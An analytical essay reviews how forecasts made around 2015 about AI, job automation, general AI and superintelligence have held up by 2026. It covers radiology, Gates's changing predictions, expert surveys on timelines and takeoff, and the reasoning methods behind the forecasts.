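In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Radiology was a reasonable job to choose because scans are digital, hospitals have millions of them with diagnoses attached, and researchers can check a model's answers against what doctors later found. In 2017, a Stanford team including Andrew Ng built a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than the average of four radiologists. By 2025, US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology.

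Some of these systems now save a lot of work. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women compared standard breast screening, where two radiologists read every scan, with screening where AI assigned the riskier scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. The radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do.

General-purpose models started further behind but are catching up quickly. On Radiology's Last Exam, a set of 50 difficult cases, specialists got 83% right in 2025 and trainees got 45%. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 30% that September, and Google's Gemini 3 got 51% two months later. Models have improved considerably in the year since.

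Yet hospitals want more radiologists than they can find. In September 2025, the researcher Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that US training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay was about $520,000, up 48% since 2015, while consumer prices had risen by more than a third. The country had about 37,000 radiologists in 2023. The Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than when Hinton spoke.

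Mousa gave several reasons. Many models detect only one or a few conditions, and their accuracy can drop sharply at a hospital whose scanners or patients differ from those in the training data. Regulators set a higher standard for software that works without a doctor, and some insurers will not cover a diagnosis that AI makes alone. Reading scans also took up only 36% of radiologists' time in one study of three hospitals. They spent the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching.

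Demand for scans can also rise when each one takes less time. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images in the 2000s, each scan took less time to process, and doctors ordered many more of them. If AI halves the time a radiologist needs for each scan and doctors order twice as many, hospitals need the same number of radiologists.

In 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a fair defence of his view of the technology, since machines can now match or beat radiologists at some reading tasks and he did say that it might take ten years. But it does not justify his career advice, because a young doctor who followed it would have avoided a well-paid profession that was short of staff.

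### Why jobs change later than AI does

Radiology has unusually strict rules, but the same delay exists in most of the economy. According to SIEPR, the Census Bureau estimates that only about 20% of US firms use AI, and those firms mostly use it occasionally or in just one or two departments.

Companies spent heavily on personal computers in the 1980s, but here too the economic benefits were not clear until the late 1990s. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Before they saw those benefits, companies had to buy suitable software, retrain their staff and reorganise their offices.

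Software development has had a much shorter delay. Programmers can try a new AI tool on their own computers, test the code it writes and undo most mistakes, all without a regulator's permission. Even so, widespread use has not led to mass layoffs. SIEPR reported that employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing, though more slowly, and that advertisements for software developers grew faster over the past year than those for other jobs. When software becomes cheaper to write, customers may want more of it, as doctors did with scans.

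These delays help explain why events didn't happen in the expected order. In 2015, image recognition was already good enough that narrow AI seemed likely to take over particular jobs soon, one after another. In 2022, before employers had replaced many workers this way, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could attempt almost any kind of written work. A forecaster could have been right that narrow AI would eventually replace many workers but wrong that it would do so before more general systems arrived.

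### Are today's systems general?

People who disagree about whether artificial general intelligence exists often agree on what current systems can do but have different standards for how much a system must do to qualify.

The loosest common definition of AGI requires only breadth. In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, argued in the magazine *Noema* that AGI was already here. Unlike earlier, narrow systems, a language model could discuss almost any subject and do tasks it had not been specifically trained for. They compared these models to ENIAC, which was slow and unreliable but was still the first general-purpose electronic computer. The systems of 2026 easily meet this definition.

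In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues proposed a stricter definition, which required AI to match the range and skill of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. They divided those abilities into ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and memory, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 did well on knowledge and mathematics but scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which human employees do in their first week. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so the best current systems would probably score higher, but they would still have to do well in all ten areas to qualify.

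OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2025, the best systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on one set of economically valuable tasks, according to research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Systems have improved a great deal since, but those were desk tasks with clear instructions. Much paid work involves lifting, driving, repairing or looking after someone, and AI does not outperform people at most of that. AI is even further from meeting the 2016 survey's definition of human-level AI, which covers every task.

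Gates used a demanding definition too. Fortune (2023) reported that in March 2023 he described AGI as software that could learn any task or subject, and thought it could be ten to a hundred years away. ChatGPT had been out for four months by then, so he did not think its breadth made it AGI.

The work-based definitions of general AI make it hard to test whether AI replaced many workers first. AI that outperforms people at most valuable work must also outperform them at a lot of it. So if both stages are judged by what AI can do, "AI can do many jobs" cannot come after "AI is general", and the forecast deserves little credit because it could not have been wrong. It is a real prediction only if the jobs stage means that AI has actually replaced workers, or if "general" means something less than being able to do most jobs.

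### The case for each order

In the forecasters' favor, machines with nothing close to general intelligence replaced many workers long before ChatGPT. Robots welded and painted cars, and office software took over payroll calculations and filing. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that industrial robots reduced US employment by about 400,000 jobs between 1990 and 2007.

This is true, but it had mostly happened before 2014, so the forecasters could not have been predicting it. Most of those robots also repeated fixed movements and learned nothing. 400,000 jobs was only about 0.3% of US employment, much less than "a lot of jobs" suggests.

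The better argument for the predicted order is that today's systems are not what people in 2015 meant by general AI. The White House's 2016 definition covered all mental work, and a model that can prove a theorem but cannot run a small office for a year without help falls short of that. If a system that meets this definition is still some years away, employers have time to replace many workers with the limited systems they already have.

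The argument for the reverse order is that AI has affected office work mostly through a few models that each do legal work, programming and customer service. If AI did cause the fall in young people's employment, that AI was already much more general than anything that existed in 2015. The narrow systems that forecasters expected to replace workers first, such as driverless trucks and programs that read scans, have replaced few people.

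The forecasters expected limited machines to take over large parts of the economy while anything resembling general intelligence remained remote. On this evidence, the reverse is closer to what happened. Broadly capable models arrived while people were still doing most of the work in nearly every occupation. The predicted order is defensible only if AGI is defined strictly enough that it has not yet arrived, and even then, the mass replacement of workers has yet to happen.

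### What Gates expects now

Bill Gates published an essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, on 26 August 2026 (Gates, 2026). He expects AI to take on work in law, customer service, medicine, software and manufacturing "over the course of a decade rather than a few generations" (quoted in CBS News, *Bill Gates issues stark warning about AI's impact on American jobs*, 2026). He wrote that without the right policies, there will be "far fewer" jobs than today.

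Gates does not think earlier technologies are much of a guide. When machines took over farm work, people had generations to move into jobs that required thinking. AI can do the thinking as well. According to CTV News, he considers entry-level and mid-level positions the most exposed, with manual jobs to follow as robots become cheaper. He expects construction and hospitality to be affected by the end of the decade.

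He also proposed that societies keep some jobs for people even if machines could do them. In an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), he mentioned childcare and jury service as possible examples. He thinks retraining will not be enough, because AI will eventually outperform people at so many kinds of work.

Gates's warning about control is more immediate. He told Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, that risks from cyberattacks, biology and the control of AI are "all like flashing either yellow or red". He also said that "other than robots, I'd say the bad stuff is imminent." According to ABC News' *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (2026), he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide but does not expect one.

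| | Gates in January 2015 | Gates in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Robots pick fruit and move patients within ten years | Robots start to affect construction and hospitality by about 2030 |
| Programming | "Safe for now", though this might change for the next generation | One of the first kinds of work that AI disrupts |
| Serious job losses | Unlikely within ten years, possible in 20 to 30 | Within about a decade |
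| AI that people may not be able to control | A few decades after machines do many jobs | Warning signs already visible |

Gates has barely changed his dates for job losses. In 2015, he thought AI could cause a dramatic problem for employment between 2035 and 2045, and he now expects the disruption by about 2036. Unlike before, he expects people to lose desk jobs to AI before most physical ones. He also expects the control problem to begin decades earlier than he once did, before most of the job losses.

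Gates's new view of jobs is still a forecast, and growing demand for software developers is some evidence against it. But it conflicts with his 2015 answer that job losses would come first and machine intelligence would become a concern a few decades later. If he is right about the warning signs, that order was wrong. His prediction that machines would do many jobs without being superintelligent could still come true.

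## Are the stages decades apart?

In surveys from 2012 to 2016, the typical AI expert expected superintelligence to arrive two or three decades after human-level AI, and saw only about a 10% chance of it arriving within two years. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, because people do not agree that human-level AI exists. We also have good reason to doubt them, because in 2016, researchers who answered two versions of almost the same question about human-level AI gave dates 77 years apart.

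Bill Gates's "few decades" referred to a different gap, which starts when machines do many jobs. Whether he was right depends mainly on the date one picks for that start.

### The gap experts expected after human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, and 170 of 549 people (31%) replied. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI existed, meaning AI that could do most professions as well as a typical human. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. They then asked people to assume that HLMI existed and estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within the next two years, and within the next 30.

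| Group | Replies | Even chance of HLMI | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

People from the conferences on general AI expected the shortest gap, and sent 42% of the replies. Most of them thought the field should be working towards general AI, so they may have been more optimistic than other researchers. The most-cited authors are probably a better guide to mainstream opinion, although only 29 of them replied. Those 29 gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years of HLMI. For the whole sample, drawing a straight line between the two-year and 30-year answers puts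 the chance at 50% after about 19 years.

Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They urged 28 non-respondents to answer, and three did, too few to show how much the missing sceptics would have changed the results.

In the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median chance that the later stage would follow HLMI was 10% within two years and 50% within 30, according to AI Impacts. These figures are close to the answers of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but both stages were harder to reach in the 2016 survey. HLMI had to beat human workers at every task, and the later stage was AI "vastly better than humans at all professions".

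The 30-year answer from 2016 looks too low for the question researchers were asked. AI counted as vastly better if it was vastly more capable or vastly cheaper than people. Elsewhere in the survey, AI Impacts told respondents that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years. At that rate, running the same AI would cost 1/8,000 as much after 30 years. An AI that was barely cheaper than human workers when HLMI arrived would become thousands of times cheaper without getting any smarter. Hardware may not improve that fast, but even a hundredfold fall in cost seems enough. Many respondents probably ignored cost and thought only about intelligence.

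### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought that Bostrom's surveys made superintelligence look closer than most experts believed. In March 2016 the main American association of AI researchers, the AAAI, sent a one-question poll on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are senior researchers. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 people (41%) who replied:

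- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell disagreed, pointing out that Etzioni had not asked about threats. Russell, one of the best-known researchers warning about the risk, had himself answered "more than 25 years". Müller and Bostrom had asked the most-cited authors about harm, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

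Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed about dates. If most of the top authors thought the chance of human-level AI would not reach 50% until 2050 or later, they would naturally put superintelligence more than 25 years away. Bostrom thought the experts in his surveys had given too little probability to late dates, and his book did not claim that a breakthrough was near.

Their criticism is right, and Etzioni's poll also measured the time from 2016 to superintelligence rather than the gap between stages. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence a month later would have chosen "more than 25 years", and so would someone who expected human-level AI in 2020 and superintelligence in 2060. The poll is evidence that senior researchers thought superintelligence was distant, but it does not show whether they expected a fast or a slow takeoff.

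In his November 2016 response, Etzioni agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and said "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements. His respondents were right about the first ten years, which ended in March 2026 without a system that beat the best people in practically every field. The forecast of the 67.5% who chose "more than 25 years" can't be confirmed before 2041.

### Bostrom's argument for a short gap

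Bostrom's main reason for taking a short gap seriously is that AI research is itself intellectual work. Once machines can do it as well as people, they can help to build a better machine, which will be better at the research, and so on. Müller and Bostrom summarised this argument in the introduction to their survey and used the usual name for the result, an "intelligence explosion". In his book, Bostrom wrote it as a ratio:

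speed of improvement = research effort ÷ difficulty of further improvement

Bostrom called the effort put into improving AI "optimization power" and the difficulty of improving it "recalcitrance". Before AI reaches human level, people supply nearly all the effort, which grows only as fast as labs can hire and fund them. Later, AI supplies most of it, so each improvement in AI also increases the effort that goes into the next one. A lab with one AI as good as a leading researcher can also run thousands of copies if it has enough computers.

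Whether progress speeds up depends heavily on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose, for example, that the first major improvement takes two years and each improvement doubles the speed of research. If all improvements need the same amount of work, the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months, and any number of them would fit within four years. If each needs twice as much work as the one before, each takes two years and there is no explosion. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes three years and the third four and a half, so progress slows down.

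Bostrom also thought people exaggerate the distance between an ordinary mind and a brilliant one. He argued that the two are close together compared with the full range of possible minds, and that AI might pass from one to the other quickly.

The evidence from narrow AI is mixed. A program first beat a human in a chess tournament in 1967, and it took another 30 years for one to beat the world champion in a match. In mathematics, AI's first gold-medal score at the Olympiad for school students came only 16 months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though a professional mathematician guided that proof. Mathematics is probably a better comparison for AI research than chess, because both involve long arguments and new ideas. But AI can often check a proof in minutes, while testing an idea about AI may require training a large model.

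### The case for a long gap

The best argument for a gap of decades is that AI research needs more than intelligence. It also needs computers, data and experimental results, and someone has to build the chip factories and power stations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions two bottlenecks, ambiguous research goals and the long time it takes to find out whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. If improvements also get harder to find, as in the last version of the example, extra effort may only keep progress at its old pace.

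Experiments that nobody can hurry would limit the pace of research even if AI thought infinitely fast. If they took up a third of research time, AI could speed up research by at most a factor of three. Progress that would have taken 30 years could still be made in 10, so a bottleneck of this size is not enough to justify a gap of several decades. A gap that long would require either that almost no part of research can be sped up, or that superintelligence is much further beyond human level than 30 years of ordinary progress.

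In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked 71 researchers how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half as much researcher effort, and the median answer was 30% less. It asked another 64 how much less progress there would have been if hardware had become 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times cheaper, and the median answer was 50% less. In their view, computing mattered at least as much as researcher effort, which supports the idea of a bottleneck.

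Their answers do not imply a long gap, though. If halving the effort cuts progress by 30%, and the same relationship holds at any scale, then multiplying the effort by 100 makes progress about 11 times faster, so thirty years of progress would take less than three. This figure deserves little weight because it is extrapolated so far from a question about halving, but it shows that someone can believe in strongly diminishing returns and still expect a short gap.

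Forecasters were still divided in 2025. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. The survey asked how likely it was that six years of AI progress, as much as occurred from 2018 to 2024, would soon happen in two. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%. Most of these forecasters therefore thought that even such AI would probably not triple the pace of progress.

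The case for a long gap is strongest if superintelligence must also outdo people at physical work. Even a brilliant AI would need time to design better robots, build factories for them and test them safely around people. A short gap is easier to imagine for mathematics, programming and AI research. AI already does a growing share of the leading labs' research, so better evidence of how much AI speeds up its own development should come soon.

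### Every task by 2061 but every job by 2138

Grace and colleagues asked most of the researchers in their 2016 survey when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave an even chance of this happening within 45 years, by 2061. A smaller group was asked when all occupations would be "fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do it better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues call this full automation of labor, and the group gave it an even chance within 122 years, by 2138.

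Together, the answers imply that for about 75 years, machines will be better and cheaper than people at every task but still unable to do some jobs. In *Do AI Experts Exist?*, Peter (2017) reacted with "Huh?" and tried to explain the gap by suggesting that some jobs might consist mostly of having status.

The two dates should be close together, because jobs are made up of tasks. If machines can do each of a radiologist's tasks better and more cheaply, and can also organise those tasks, then they can do a radiologist's job. Jobs in which people prefer a human can't explain the long gap, because respondents were told to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

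If anything, full automation of labor should come first. People do many tasks that are not part of any job, so building a machine that can do every task is harder than building one that can do every job. AI Impacts noted that its respondents had forecast the two milestones in a logically impossible order.

Each person answered only one of the questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held similar views on average, and the 77-year gap must come almost entirely from the difference between the questions. The gap also appears within regions. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years and every job in 104, while those who had studied in North America expected 74 and 169 years.

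Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found the same pattern in their October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The respondents expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but not every job until 2116. The team had by then seen this pattern in three surveys and wrote that they did not know what caused it.

They suggest some possible causes. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about all jobs first had to consider four particular occupations, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the job that seems hardest to automate will probably give a later date.

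Respondents may also have interpreted the words differently. "Task" can suggest something short and well defined, like folding a shirt, while "occupation" suggests years of responsibility for messy problems. Some may have thought of tasks as mental work and of jobs as including physical work. Others may have given the date when employers would actually replace everyone, although the question was only about what machines could do. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a careful review of such forecasts, makes this mistake when it describes full automation of labor as requiring "economic deployment".

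If enough respondents made that mistake, the 77 years are partly a forecast of slow adoption. Those respondents would have expected general AI to arrive long before all workers were replaced, nearly the opposite of what Gates said. The survey cannot show whether they believed this.

### How much the wording changed the answers

Grace and colleagues got their headline dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. The raw answers show the same difference between tasks and jobs. This table gives the medians from AI Impacts for 2016 and from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) for 2023.

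| Question | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until an even chance that machines can do every task | 40 | 20 |
| Years until an even chance that machines can do every job | 90 | 70 |
| Chance that machines can do every task within 20 years | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that machines can do every job within 20 years | 0.01% | 2% |

In 2016, the chance within 20 years was a thousand times higher for tasks than for jobs.

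Asking for a probability instead of a number of years also changed the forecasts, as it had for the 32 milestones. In 2016, researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI typically said 40. Others, asked for the probability that HLMI would arrive within 40 years, typically said 30%. The effect was still large in 2023, when the forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years with the first wording and 34 with the second.

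In 2016, the median answers from people given the same set of questions were slightly inconsistent. The median was 100 years for a job they had picked as one of the last that machines would be able to do, but 90 years for all jobs, which include that one. Because these are medians, few individuals may have made the mistake, but it suggests that people were not reasoning carefully about dates this remote.

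Averages also hide how much researchers disagree. In the 2023 data, Adamczewski found one large group who thought machines would almost certainly be able to do every job by 2100 and another who thought this almost impossible, so an average date in the early 2100s describes neither group. He prefers to combine the questions about tasks and jobs, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also found that people quote the date for tasks, 2047, far more often than the later date for jobs.

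These effects are larger than the gap the experts expected between human-level AI and superintelligence. If changing "task" to "occupation" can move a predicted date by 70 years, a forecast of 30 years between two stages is too imprecise to distinguish a slow takeoff from a moderate one.

The forecasts of the gap look more stable, because the median chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI was 10% in 2012–13, 2016, 2022 and 2023. But the surveys always asked about the gap in much the same way, by asking how likely superintelligence was within two years and within 30 years of HLMI. For almost every other question, that wording produced later dates than asking for a number of years. If researchers had been asked how many years after HLMI superintelligence would arrive, they would probably have given a shorter gap.

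In *FAQ*, Grace defends the surveys as a record of what researchers believe, and says her team varies the wording to find out how much it matters. She sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. That seems right, since the surveys are good evidence that most researchers in 2016 did not expect a sudden takeoff but reveal little about whether one will happen.

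### How the expected dates have moved

Although nobody can score the gap yet, the surveys do show how expectations changed. The dates in this table are for an even chance.

| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every job | Chance of vastly better AI within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 50% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 60% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 60% |

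In the six years to 2022, the date for every task moved by only one year. It then moved by 13 years in little more than one, after the release of ChatGPT. The date for every job moved later and then much earlier, which is another sign that researchers had no firm opinion about it. (The 2023 survey's paper gives the 2016 date for every job as 2136, two years earlier than the original.)

Researchers changed their forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, but hardly changed their forecasts of how soon superintelligence would follow. The chance they gave of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI stayed at 10%, and the chance within 30 years rose slightly. The typical respondent seems to have treated the timing of the two stages as separate questions, though expecting the first sooner might be a reason to expect the second sooner too.

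Other forecasts have moved further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that forecasts on the website Metaculus for its two definitions of general AI fell from about 50 years away to about five. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a group of forecasters, mostly people who follow AI closely and expect fast progress, whose median was 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, compared the group's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so one year's accuracy did not show whose longer-term forecasts were right.

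Later dates are still common among experts. In April and May 2026, a large panel gave a median of 2050 for general AI, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The superforecasters on the panel said 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines general AI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. In 2013, the most-cited authors had also said 2050, but for machines that did most professions only as well as a typical person. The panel made its forecasts before AI solved the famous mathematical problems of autumn 2026, and its next forecasts may give earlier dates.

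### What can be scored in 2026

Some of the earliest dates have passed. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, and machines could not do the work of most professions that year. The 2016 survey's combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and machines could not do every task better than people by the end of that year. We learn very little from these results, because a forecaster who gives something a 10% chance expects it not to happen.

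A 2009 poll gives a better test of a predicted gap. It asked 21 people at a conference on general AI when machines would have an even chance of reaching three milestones. Müller and Bostrom report median estimates of 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing the Turing test (being taken for a human in conversation), and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Chatbots could clearly pass most written exams for nine-year-olds by 2023. People still argue about the Turing test because it has many versions. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is important enough to count as Nobel-quality research, even though Alpöge helped to find it. On that reading, the respondents got the order of the first and last tests right, but even these optimists expected a gap of 15 years when it was actually about four. This is a single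 example from a tiny group unusually interested in general AI.

The gap between human-level AI and superintelligence is harder to test because its start depends on how human-level AI is defined. By the loosest definition, general AI already existed in 2023. If so, Bostrom's fast takeoff of minutes, hours or days did not happen, since more than three years have passed without superintelligence. A takeoff lasting a few years remains possible. Under the strict 2016 definition, none of these forecasts can be tested yet.

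Another problem with the strict definition is that superintelligence could arrive before human-level AI. AI has advanced unevenly, so it might become far better than people in nearly every field while robots are still worse at some ordinary manual task. It would then be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, which allows a few exceptions, but would not yet have reached HLMI by the 2016 definition.

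### Two ways to start Gates's clock

Gates's "few decades" could be counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, though that is a generous reading because attempting written work is not the same as doing a job. They could also be counted from the year when machines have replaced workers on a large scale, which Gates now expects by about 2036.

The table shows how long the gap would be if superintelligence arrived in 2030, 2050 or 2065. These years are examples, not forecasts. A gap of two decades or more counts as "a few decades".

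| Superintelligence arrives in | Counting from 2022 | Counting from 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8 years: too short | 6 years *before* the jobs stage: wrong order |
| 2050 | 28 years: correct | 14 years: too short |
| 2065 | 43 years: correct | 29 years: correct |

If superintelligence arrives in 2050, Gates will have been right about the gap by the first count but wrong by the second, even if everyone agrees on what happened.

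His forecast does worse if the gap ends when AI becomes "strong enough to be a concern", which is the endpoint he gave. If his August 2026 warning about controlling AI marks that point, it came less than four years after ChatGPT and about ten years before machines are expected to replace workers on a large scale. His "few decades" is then wrong whether the gap starts with ChatGPT or with the large-scale replacement of workers.

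## Which ways of reasoning predicted well?

None of the methods people used in 2014–2016 reliably put AI's advances in the right order. People who extrapolated computing power gave some of the best dates for general AI, but they could not tell from computing power which tasks machines would do first. People who ranked tasks mostly went by how hard the work is for humans, or by lists of unsolved engineering problems. Both approaches placed mathematics and writing too late relative to physical work.

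Few forecasters explained their reasoning in full, so one often has to infer it from what they predicted.

### What experts thought would produce human-level AI

Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked the experts in their 2012–13 survey which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. People could choose as many as they liked from a list of 17 options, which included these ten:

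| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs for a whole mind) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms found by studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| A method nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
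| No method will ever work | 17.8% |

Most of the progress since then has come from training neural networks on large datasets with faster hardware. Fewer than 40% of respondents chose each of these three, and at most 35.5% can have chosen all of them. The most popular answer, cognitive science, has contributed much less directly. The experts did have some evidence for neural networks, but it was recent. A deep network had won the main image-recognition contest only a few months earlier.

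Müller and Bostrom call the options an eclectic mix and attach little significance to the particular choices. Someone who ticked "neural networks" in 2013 might have imagined something very different from a chatbot.

The approaches people chose also had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave. People who were counting on faster hardware apparently didn't give different dates from people who were waiting for a method nobody had thought of, even though hardware was improving at a steady pace. This suggests that most experts had not based their dates on a theory of how anyone would build human-level AI.

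### Extrapolating computing power

The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated how many calculations per second a human brain performs, projected when computers would match it, and allowed some years for the software to catch up. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he began studying rates of technological change because he thought bad timing was the main reason technology businesses fail.

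In 2014 Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029, as he had for years. He predicted that the "Singularity", when machine intelligence would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence, would follow 16 years later, in 2045. Nobody can score this staged forecast yet. His 2029 date looks more plausible now than it did in 2014, when the median expert in Müller and Bostrom's recent survey had said 2040.

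Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, explained his forecast for human-level AI in a blog post at the end of 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years and predicted that they would reach about 10^18 calculations per second by 2020. Frontier, an American machine, was the first to reach that speed on the standard test he used, in 2022. He thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive around 2025. His average date was 2028, and he was 90% confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036.

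Legg based those dates on expected progress in algorithms as well as computing power. He concluded that computers would soon be fast enough and that the main question was "whether we can find the right algorithms". He expected to find them partly in neuroscience. The brain appeared to use reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, and he guessed that within ten years machine-learning methods would be able to do what the cortex does. In the comments he dismissed cognitive science as shaky and speculative, three years before it ranked first in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

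Legg was largely right about machine learning but less right about the route to human-level AI. When an interviewer asked him in 2011 for a milestone that would indicate human-level AI was within five years, he suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from the screen and apply what it learned in one game to another. DeepMind spent years on games, but the systems that now write software and prove theorems learned mostly from text.

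Legg's confidence is also hard to justify from what he knew in 2009. One reader, Carl Shulman, asked how he could be 90% sure when people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg replied that the very few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields gave roughly similar dates, but admitted that this might reflect whom he had asked. He has hardly changed his mind since. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* reports that in December 2025 he still thought a minimal form of AGI was probably about two years away.

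### Hanson's case for brain emulation

Hanson used extrapolation too but reached a very different date. He asked AI researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and they typically said 5 to 10%. At that pace, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years in total. He expected brain emulation to take only about a century, so he predicted it would come first.

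Emulation had one advantage as a forecast: its timing seemed easier to estimate. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) distinguish problems that need "grind", meaning work and money, from those that need "insight". With enough grind, a team can be confident of solving the first kind, and outsiders can estimate how long it will take, but nobody can predict when an insight will come. The three thought emulation was one of the few routes to AI for which someone had made a convincing case that grind would be enough. Engineers would need better brain scans, better models of cells and faster computers, but they would not need to understand how intelligence works.

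But copying the human brain can take longer than designing AI, even if the time it needs is easier to estimate. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a working copy would require more than a wiring diagram. Meanwhile, designed AI has gone from labelling photographs to helping mathematicians prove new theorems.

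Hanson's prediction that emulations would come before human-level designed AI could still technically turn out right, because nobody has built designed AI that meets the strictest definitions of human level. His more specific claim, that other AI would be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrived, has almost certainly failed. The researchers he asked were probably right that progress had been slow, but he wrongly assumed that it would stay slow.

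Other experts disagreed about emulation. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 46% of the people from conferences on general AI chose it as a promising approach, but none of the most-cited authors did. This was the only large difference between the groups on that question, and the most-cited authors look right so far.

Hanson also treated the growth of brains, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions, and used their timing to predict when the next would come and how fast it would be. Armstrong and colleagues tested this kind of argument by asking whether the pattern would have held if history had gone slightly differently. Industry might have started with the ancient Greeks, or much later if Europe had lacked coal. If the dates of past revolutions depended on such accidents, they are weak evidence about the date of the next.

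### Judging difficulty by human standards

The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to do laundry decades before they could prove theorems. Nobody asked them why, but the obvious explanation is that they went by how many people can do each task. If machines have to acquire skills in the same order as people, they will learn to prove theorems last.

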